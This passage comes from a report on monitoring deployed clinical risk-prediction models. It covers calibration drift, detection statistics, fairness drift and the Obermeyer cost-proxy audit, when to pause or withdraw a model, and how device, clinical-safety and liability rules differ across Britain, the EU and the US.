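| System | c-statistic: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Specialist diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Scan-based risk | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

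In the two acute-care systems, the calibration slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the c-statistic had hardly moved. In the scan-based model, however, the c-statistic also fell early. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar pattern in hospital models of acute kidney injury, which ranked patients by risk about as well after nine years even though their calibration had worsened. A team that monitors only the c-statistic will often be late to detect worsening calibration.

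Kopanitsa reads the falling slopes as degradation, but some of the fall could instead mean that ward staff were preventing predicted events.

### How many events it takes

Suppose that a model predicts too few events and the true number is 20% higher. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio is:

**(O ÷ E) × exp(±1.96 ÷ √O)**

O is the number of observed events and E is the number expected. For an O/E ratio of 1.2, the lower 95% confidence limit reaches 1 when 1.96 ÷ √O equals ln(1.2), or 0.182, so √O is 10.75 and O is about 116.

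A practice with ten events a year would take nearly 12 years to record that many events, by which time the model would probably have changed. Even then, the practice would miss the problem about half the time because the observed ratio would fall below 1.2.

| True excess of events | Observed events for an even chance of detection | For an 80% chance | Practices with ten events a year needed for an 80% chance within a year |
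|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 423 | 864 | 86 |
| 20% | 116 | 236 | 24 |
| 50% | 24 | 48 | 5 |

A single practice can detect only large errors. If it expects ten events, it will see 17 or more about 3% of the time even when the model is right. Practices therefore have to pool their data, through a regional body, a research network or the software supplier. But pooling dilutes the effect of a fault in one supplier's product. If 12 practices expect ten events each, and one has 30 while the rest have ten, the combined ratio of observed to expected events is only 1.17. The pooled figures should also be broken down by supplier, software version and practice.

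### Looking more than once

A team that tests a good model every month will eventually get a false alarm. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), testing ten times at the 5% significance level raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level instead reduced it to 3%, but the team has to decide the number of tests in advance.

Anytime-valid tests let a team check a model after every patient while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. A simple version compares the model with a rival hypothesis, for example that the true risk is 12% when the model predicts 10%. The team starts with a total of 1. It multiplies the total by 12/10, or 1.2, for each patient who has the event, and by 88/90, or 0.978, for each patient who does not. If the model is right, the expected total stays at 1 after any number of patients, and the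 chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team therefore raises the alarm at 20. If the true risk is 12%, this takes about 1,400 patients on average, about 170 of whom have the event. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) develops anytime-valid monitoring for models used in lending.

This version is slow to detect a model that becomes inaccurate after a long accurate period. After 5,000 patients with correct predictions, the total would typically shrink to about 1/20,000. If the risk then rose to 12%, the total would take about 6,200 more patients to reach 20, instead of 1,400.

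A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart solves this by discarding evidence of past good performance. It adds the logarithms of the same numbers, so each event adds 0.182 and each patient without one subtracts 0.022, but the sum never goes below zero. The chart signals when the sum crosses a set limit. Even a perfect model will eventually trigger a signal, so the team chooses a limit that makes false alarms tolerably rare. To detect overestimation, the team uses a separate chart with a rival risk below the prediction. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the CUSUM chart to detect loss of calibration more generally, and applies it to image classification.

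Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) detects drift and adjusts how much history it uses. It keeps a window of recent prediction errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the model's performance is stable and shrinks after a change. The patients whose errors remain in the window are suitable data for updating the model.

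With enough patients, as in a large health system, a test will detect a decline in a model's performance that is too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a decline to tolerate. If the c-statistic was 0.76 at launch and the tolerance is 0.03, monitoring triggers an alert only when the data show that the c-statistic has fallen below 0.73.

### While ten-year outcomes are unknown

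A team can check part of a ten-year prediction long before the ten years are up. A ten-year risk of 10% corresponds to about 1% a year, or slightly less at first because risk rises with age. Among 10,000 such patients, the model would predict about 100 events in the first year. If the true event rate were 20% higher, the team would have roughly an even chance of detecting the difference after one year.

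A better method uses everyone who has had a score in the past ten years. The team works out the risk that the model implies for each person in the current year, adds up these risks, and compares the total with the number of events that year. Someone scored in 2018 contributes their ninth year of follow-up, and someone scored in 2025 contributes their second. This tests the whole ten-year curve against current disease rates. The method requires saved scores and a model with a published baseline risk for each year.

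Neither method removes the effect of treatment, so the team needs prescribing data to interpret a ratio below 1. The team can also score patients using their records from ten years ago and count the outcomes since then, but this tests the model on the care of a decade ago.

Until outcomes accumulate, the checks on software, inputs and flags matter most. They would detect a mapping fault like the one in SystmOne, but not a general fall in heart disease among people with the same risk factors.

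### When the average hides a group

A model can stay accurate overall while becoming less accurate for some patients. Davis and colleagues use the term fairness drift for changes over time in how much a model's performance differs between groups of patients. They studied it in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, not in primary care, and their models were never in clinical use. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then ran the models on each quarter's patients from 2014 to 2023, once unchanged and once with automatic monitoring. When the drift detector Adwin found that calibration was worsening, a further test chose the smallest adequate update. This process updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

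Without updates, the pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had developed between them. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Updates returned this gap almost to its original size in the readmission model, narrowed it in the mortality model and did not change it in the pneumonia model.

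The choice of measure also mattered. In the pneumonia model, the gap in calibration between women and men narrowed, but only because calibration worsened for men. Updating then helped men more than women, which restored the gap. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because men had 91% of the operations. For example, if a model overestimates men's risk, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.8, and the ratio for women is 1, the overall ratio is about 0.82. Multiplying every prediction by 0.82 nearly corrects the men's scores but makes the women's 18% too low.

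The study was exploratory and did not fully correct for the many trends it tested, but it does show that a team should check the model in each group before and after every update. In primary care, these groups should include people in deprived areas and people with incomplete records, whose scores may be least reliable.

Errors are hard to detect in small groups of patients. If a group has a tenth of all events, detecting an error in it requires pooling data from ten times as many practices as detecting the same error across all patients. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It is more sensible to choose a few groups in advance and report their confidence intervals, recognising that a wide interval is not evidence of fairness.

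### The score that predicted cost instead of illness

Checking calibration by race would not have exposed the best-known failure of this kind. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), an audit of a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's primary care doctor to consider putting them forward.

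The score did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care over the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably partly because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in it. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

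The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors corrected little of this, and much less than choosing a better outcome for the model to predict would have. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen.

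Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the model's target from cost to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was calculated on existing data, and the audit did not measure whether anyone's care improved.

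Regulators reacted within a day of publication. New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the score, and told it to prove that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In the letter, the departments called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health-research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in healthcare algorithms.

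Monitoring teams should compare groups on the need the programme is meant to meet, as well as on the outcome the model predicts. This also applies to models trained on diagnosis codes if doctors miss the disease more often in one group.

### Why accuracy cannot show benefit

An accurate score helps patients only if someone acts on it and the action works. PRISM ranked patients reasonably well, but the trial found no convincing reduction in admissions. To tell whether patients are better off, a health system needs to know what would have happened without the tool.

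A simple comparison of outcomes before and after launch cannot show whether a programme caused the change. Among the veterans, for example, events fell by a fifth between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and anyone who had introduced a new programme in between might have credited it with the improvement.

A health system that cannot install a tool everywhere at once can randomise the order in which practices receive it, as in the PRISM trial, at little extra cost. The analysis should compare practices with and without the tool in the same months and over periods of equal length. The PRISM trial's figures suggest that its periods were unequal.

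Staggered rollout leaves no comparison group once the last practice gets the tool, so it cannot show whether a benefit lasts. To find out, the system can keep the score hidden in a small random group of practices, as the American opioid trial hid its advice in the usual-care clinics. This group also helps to explain a change in calibration. If the observed-to-expected ratio falls only where clinicians see the score, the tool may be preventing events. If it falls in both groups, disease rates or recording have probably changed.

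A study comparing patients managed with and without the tool needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in events from 10% to 9%. If only a tenth of patients go without the tool, the study needs about 7,800 patients without it and 70,000 with it. Randomising whole practices raises these numbers. Ongoing comparison is therefore realistic for a region or a national supplier, but not for a single medical group.

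The health system should decide in advance when to review the results, as with a silent period before launch. If the tool works, the health system should offer it to the comparison practices. It could then use the same arrangement to test the next version against the current one.

### When to investigate, recalibrate, pause or withdraw

Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* states that regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift. Each health system therefore has to set its own limits, preferably before launch. The limits below are reasonable starting points for a model with a fixed treatment threshold.

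| Action | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Any fictional patient gets a wrong score; the missing share of an important input doubles; an input's average shifts by 0.1 standard deviations; weekly flags fall outside the range expected by chance; a control chart signals; a clinician reports a serious incident |
| Recalibrate | The pooled observed-to-expected ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.25, or the slope is below 0.8, with a confidence interval that excludes 1; the ranking is still good; and neither treatment nor a data fault explains the change |
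| Pause | Wrong scores are reaching clinicians; a required input is unavailable; alerts exceed what staff can handle; or the tool is missing many more cases in one group than before |
| Withdraw | An adequately large comparison finds harm or no worthwhile benefit; the fault returns after repair; clinicians still ignore the tool after changes to its design; or nobody will maintain it |

How far a score can drift before it needs recalibrating depends on how it is used. If the observed-to-predicted ratio is 0.8, a patient who scores 10% has a true risk of about 8%, and many people would decide differently about a statin at 8%. A larger error is acceptable in a model that only ranks patients for a phone call. Kolla and colleagues point out that recalibrating the veterans' score would not change any patient's percentile. They suggest recalibrating for small, frequent shifts and retraining for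 large, lasting ones.

Staff should be able to pause a model without waiting for statistical proof of a problem. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside preset limits. A named person needs the authority to suspend it the same day, and clinicians need an alternative, such as the previous version, a website or the usual guideline. Switching off a useful tool also harms patients, so when a fault affects one input, it may be better to show a warning and have that value entered by hand.

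A lack of benefit is harder to act on than a technical fault, because people tend to defend an accurate tool that staff like. If a comparison of outcomes with and without the tool was too small to detect a worthwhile effect, it is reasonable to keep using the tool while collecting more data. If the comparison was large enough and found no such effect, the time clinicians spend on the tool's flags is reason enough to stop using it.

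Withdrawing the software does not undo decisions clinicians have already made with it. If the system has saved the scores and inputs, it can list the patients whose treatment or referral depended on a wrong result. The reports after the SystmOne fault could not reliably identify such patients.

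## Who must check a deployed model: device, software and clinical-safety rules

A health system can set its own limits for pausing or withdrawing a risk model, but the law determines who must look for problems. A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. A university spin-out builds a model that uses age, sex, coded symptoms and blood results to estimate the chance that a patient has bowel cancer now. A record supplier adds the model to its GP software, which shows a pop-up when the estimated risk reaches 3%. The spin-out also puts the calculator on a public website.

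In Great Britain and the European Union, the doctors' version of the score and the public website are both medical devices, and the manufacturer has to monitor them. In the United States, the regulator would probably not oversee the doctors' version, but the website would count as a device. No rule in any of these places requires anyone to test the score's accuracy on a practice's own patients.

### Britain: a device that its maker can usually certify

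Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA, the UK regulator, includes decision support that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even a simple calculation. A web page that reproduces NICE's list of referral symptoms would not be a device, but one that turns a patient's symptoms into a percentage would. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.)

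Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which in law is whoever markets the product under their own name. The spin-out is the manufacturer of the website. If the record supplier sells the embedded version as part of its own product, it may be the manufacturer of that version, even though it did not develop the equation. This makes some sense, because the supplier does the code mapping.

Calculators like this usually fall into class I, the lowest-risk class. The manufacturer assembles the clinical evidence, declares that the device meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. The manufacturer must therefore validate the calculator, but no outside body has to examine that validation before launch.

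Since 16 June 2025, amended regulations on post-market surveillance have required the manufacturer to have a plan for collecting data on the device in use and to look for trends in the problems people report. For a class I device, it must write a summary report at least every three years. It must tell the MHRA about a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. A serious incident can involve indirect harm, such as a delayed cancer diagnosis that resulted from a wrong score.

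The time limit starts when the manufacturer learns of the incident, but errors in risk scores can go unnoticed. A patient whose score was 2% when it should have been 4% may not know that there was a score, and the GP sees only a late diagnosis. The regulations require the manufacturer to have a surveillance plan but not to measure calibration. A manufacturer whose plan relies mainly on complaints could follow the rules and still miss a fault like the one in SystmOne for years.

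The device regulations do not oblige practices to report incidents, but the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, tells them to report to the MHRA any device problems that could endanger patients.

Since 2022 the MHRA has planned to move much medical software out of class I, which would require outside assessors to check it. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026), from the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank in Cambridge, described the MHRA's work on software as ongoing in September 2026.

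### England's clinical-safety standards

The NHS in England also has two safety standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software, including GP practices. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and produce a risk management plan, a safety case and a hazard log, even if it already follows the international standard for managing device risks.

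NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to track each hazard in the log from detection to monitoring. For the bowel-cancer score, one hazard would be a missing code for rectal bleeding, which could lower the score and delay a referral. The supplier might guard against this by running fictional patients through the software after every update. The practice's own assessment would cover different hazards, such as an alert that reaches a temporary doctor who has had no training. Under DCB0160, the practice should also have a clinical safety officer, but few small practices are likely to employ one.

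NHS England's pages differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says compliance is "legally required". *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says, more precisely, that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. This is weaker than a duty to comply, because a body can depart from a standard after properly considering it. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a full duty to comply that also covers IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only in future revisions.

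The consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026. In 11 earlier focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory standards. They found gaps in the standards' coverage of AI, wanted stronger monitoring after launch, and thought the current means of enforcement were insufficient. Meanwhile, the NHS has simplified the assessment that suppliers complete when selling to it. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026) reports that the form in use since April has fewer questions and no longer requires the safety officer to have taken NHS Digital's training.

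### When the FDA leaves a risk score alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but a 2016 law excludes some software for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
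2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and individual test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that used coded symptoms and a single blood count would meet the first two conditions. A model that looked for a falling blood count over several tests would be harder to classify. The FDA treats repeated heart-enzyme readings over 24 hours as a pattern, which makes software that analyses them a device. However, it accepts software that reads blood glucose results in the record of someone with prediabetes.

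The FDA's 2022 guidance said that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific output, so software that produced one failed the third condition and was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the 2026 version deletes this statement. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules when software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its first example is a score for future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate a version that predicted an event within 24 hours.

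This is enforcement discretion rather than an exemption. As FDA Law Blog notes, the agency can withdraw it.

None of the FDA's examples closely matches the bowel-cancer score. The heart-risk example suggests that the agency would not regulate the doctors' version. But the guidance treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends an alert. Stroke and sepsis need treatment within hours, so they are a poor comparison for a cancer referral. The supplier could reduce the doubt by having the pop-up list several options, such as a stool test, another blood count or a referral, because a list of options meets the third condition.

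An opaque model could fail the fourth condition. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, method, data and validation results, and a warning when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it is still a device because doctors cannot see enough about its inputs, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables led to each recommendation. A regression with published weights could meet this condition more easily than a random forest with thousands of inputs, although the guidance allows both.

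The public website is different because software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, however well it explains them. The FDA may choose, under its other policies, not to enforce the device rules, so the spin-out would need to check those policies too. The January guidance lists a document on the clinical evaluation of software among them, but JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA had withdrawn its guidance of that name three weeks earlier.

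If the FDA regulates the tool, the manufacturer may need clearance before selling it and generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury. Hospitals must also report such events, but the reporting regulation exempts doctors' offices, where much of American primary care takes place.

### The end of the federal model card

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the certification rules for record software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users a set of 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its known limits, its performance and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. These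 rules cover the embedded bowel-cancer score but not the website, which is not part of certified software.

ONC's HTI-5 rule removes both requirements from 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office (GAO).

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, so low use by clinicians was the wrong test. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but the rule also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, so that figure does not show what the model cards cost.

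Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule still applies to tools outside the FDA's device review. This goes slightly too far, because developers must still explain their tools to clinicians to meet the FDA's fourth condition. But developers can decide for themselves that they meet this condition, without submitting anything to the agency, and it does not require a monitoring plan.

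Under the discrimination rule, practices that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. The bowel-cancer score uses age and sex, so this duty would apply.

### The European Union: device law now, AI duties in 2028

The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists prediction as a medical purpose, so both versions of the score are medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The manufacturer therefore needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, to check its quality system and evidence. It could sell the same score in Britain without this check.

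After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the device, keep its clinical evaluation up to date and report serious incidents within 15, ten or two days, the same limits as in Britain. Member states must encourage doctors to report problems, but the regulation itself does not require doctors to do so. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would affect how it classifies software.

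The AI Act will add duties if the score counts as AI. A machine-learning model would count, but a simple regression with fixed weights might not. For high-risk systems, the manufacturer must control the quality of the training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The practice must follow the manufacturer's instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the system, and monitor its performance. If the system appears dangerous, the practice must stop using it and tell the manufacturer.

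According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to "stand-alone" high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product law, according to the European Parliament's summary. "Stand-alone" refers to a list of uses in fields such as employment, education and migration, so a website does not necessarily qualify. Both versions of the bowel-cancer score are medical devices, so the 2028 date applies. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission may limit some of the duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

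### Who must do what

The table leaves out contracts and the general law of negligence. "US, unregulated" means a tool for clinicians that the FDA does not treat as a device or chooses not to regulate.

| Duty | Great Britain | EU | US, unregulated | US, regulated device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate before release | Manufacturer, usually without outside review | Manufacturer, with outside review | **Nobody** | Manufacturer, sometimes with FDA review |
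| Test accuracy on the practice's own patients | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | **Nobody** |
| Assess the risks of using it in the practice | In England, the practice must "have regard to" DCB0160 | **Nobody** | Practice, for discrimination only | Practice, for discrimination only |
| Report serious incidents to the regulator | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | **Nobody** | Manufacturer and hospitals, but not doctors' offices |
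| Monitor performance in use | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and the practice from August 2028 if the tool is high-risk AI | **Nobody** after 28 December 2026 | Manufacturer must investigate complaints; **nobody** has to track accuracy unless the FDA requires it |
| Tell clinicians about the tool's limits | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Record supplier until 28 December 2026, then **nobody** | Manufacturer |
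| Warn clinicians about a dangerous fault | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | **Nobody** | Manufacturer |

An unregulated American developer still has a reason to validate its tool and explain its limits, since the FDA's fourth condition calls for both. If it does neither, the tool may count as a device, and the developer would then be selling it unlawfully.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Britain, the EU and the United States have no liability law specifically for risk scores, so a court would apply general rules. Suppose the software gives a patient with bowel cancer a score of 1.8%, the GP does not refer the patient, and a hospital finds the cancer a year later at an advanced stage. Much would depend on why the score was low.

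The spin-out could be at fault if the equation underestimates risk in patients like this one, and the record supplier could be at fault if the software failed to recognise the code for rectal bleeding. The practice could be at fault if it ignored a warning about the error or failed to install a correction. The GP could be at fault even if the software worked perfectly. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and whether doing so had a logical basis. A low score would be a poor defence if the patient had described symptoms for which any competent GP would make a referral. More than one of the four can be liable. A state scheme has covered negligence claims against GPs and their staff for NHS work in England since 2019.

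Under product liability law, a patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Parliament wrote the UK's 1987 act with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether the act covers software delivered online. American states differ on whether software is a product. A new EU directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

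Contracts, such as ClinRisk's terms for the QRISK3 code, can shift the cost between companies. But in the UK, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

The hardest thing for a patient to prove may be that the delay caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months and reduced his chance of a ten-year cure from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords because his chance of a cure would have been below 50% even with prompt treatment. A patient with a faulty risk score faces the same obstacle, and must also find out that the score existed. A saved copy of the score would help the patient, as well as a GP who had acted reasonably on a wrong score.

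### The PHG Foundation's proposals

PHG Foundation reports on a project that reviewed the literature and brought together the MHRA, NHS England, record suppliers, researchers and industry. It found plenty of good models, but few that reached practices and no systematic evaluation of those that did. The project made 15 recommendations, which the foundation groups into four conditions that it says must advance together:

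- Developers of models and of record software should work together, and with clinicians, from the start.
- The NHS should have shared infrastructure, which could include libraries of tools that connect to GP software through standard interfaces.
- Regulation should make clear what evidence developers need on how a tool performs in practice.
- Manufacturers should not carry all the risk of developing tools, and should know when and how they will be paid.

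The shared library is the most promising idea for safety as well as convenience. One organisation could test each tool in every record system after an update and combine outcomes from hundreds of practices, which no practice can do alone. Each supplier would still have to map its own codes, as with Endeavour's QRISK3 service.

Shared liability could help with problems like the long delay in adding QRISK3 to GP software. The foundation doesn't say in its summary who would take on which risks. If the NHS paid for every error, a supplier would have less reason to test its code mapping. A better arrangement would leave each party responsible for the faults it can prevent and split the cost of those that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Funding should also cover monitoring, since a developer paid only to install a tool has little reason to keep checking it.

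### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules point out that useful tools can fail to reach patients, and that this harm is also invisible because no incident report records a cancer that an unavailable tool would have found. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) summarises complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond the law and held back new software. In Britain, regulatory problems restricted the trial of one cancer alert, and EMIS cited device rules when it planned to remove QRISK2. The costs are probably hardest on small university teams, which have no other products to help pay for a compliance department.

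The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that the tools work. Lighter rules also make it easier to sell a tool that wastes clinicians' time or misses most cases, as Epic's opioid score did at its default threshold.

The argument for stricter rules is that faults like the one in SystmOne can last for years when nobody has to look for them. Even after that fault was found, the MHRA at first told the public that "only a limited number of patients" might be affected. TPP later estimated that the number was in the hundreds of thousands.

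Nonalgorithmic describes recent official checks on a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, which is an insurance decision rather than a risk score. Within three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned of the demands only because a campaign group sued for the records.

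Many of the faults appear after launch, though much of the disagreement is about paperwork before it. Regulators could require less paperwork for low-risk calculators at the start and more checks once they are in use, such as tests with fictional patients after every update and a yearly comparison of predicted and observed cases for each record system. Britain's surveillance rules could allow for this if the MHRA specified which measurements a risk model's surveillance plan must include.

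The United States is reducing requirements at both stages. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts and again with every model update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small primary care practice has little bargaining power with the company that runs its records system.
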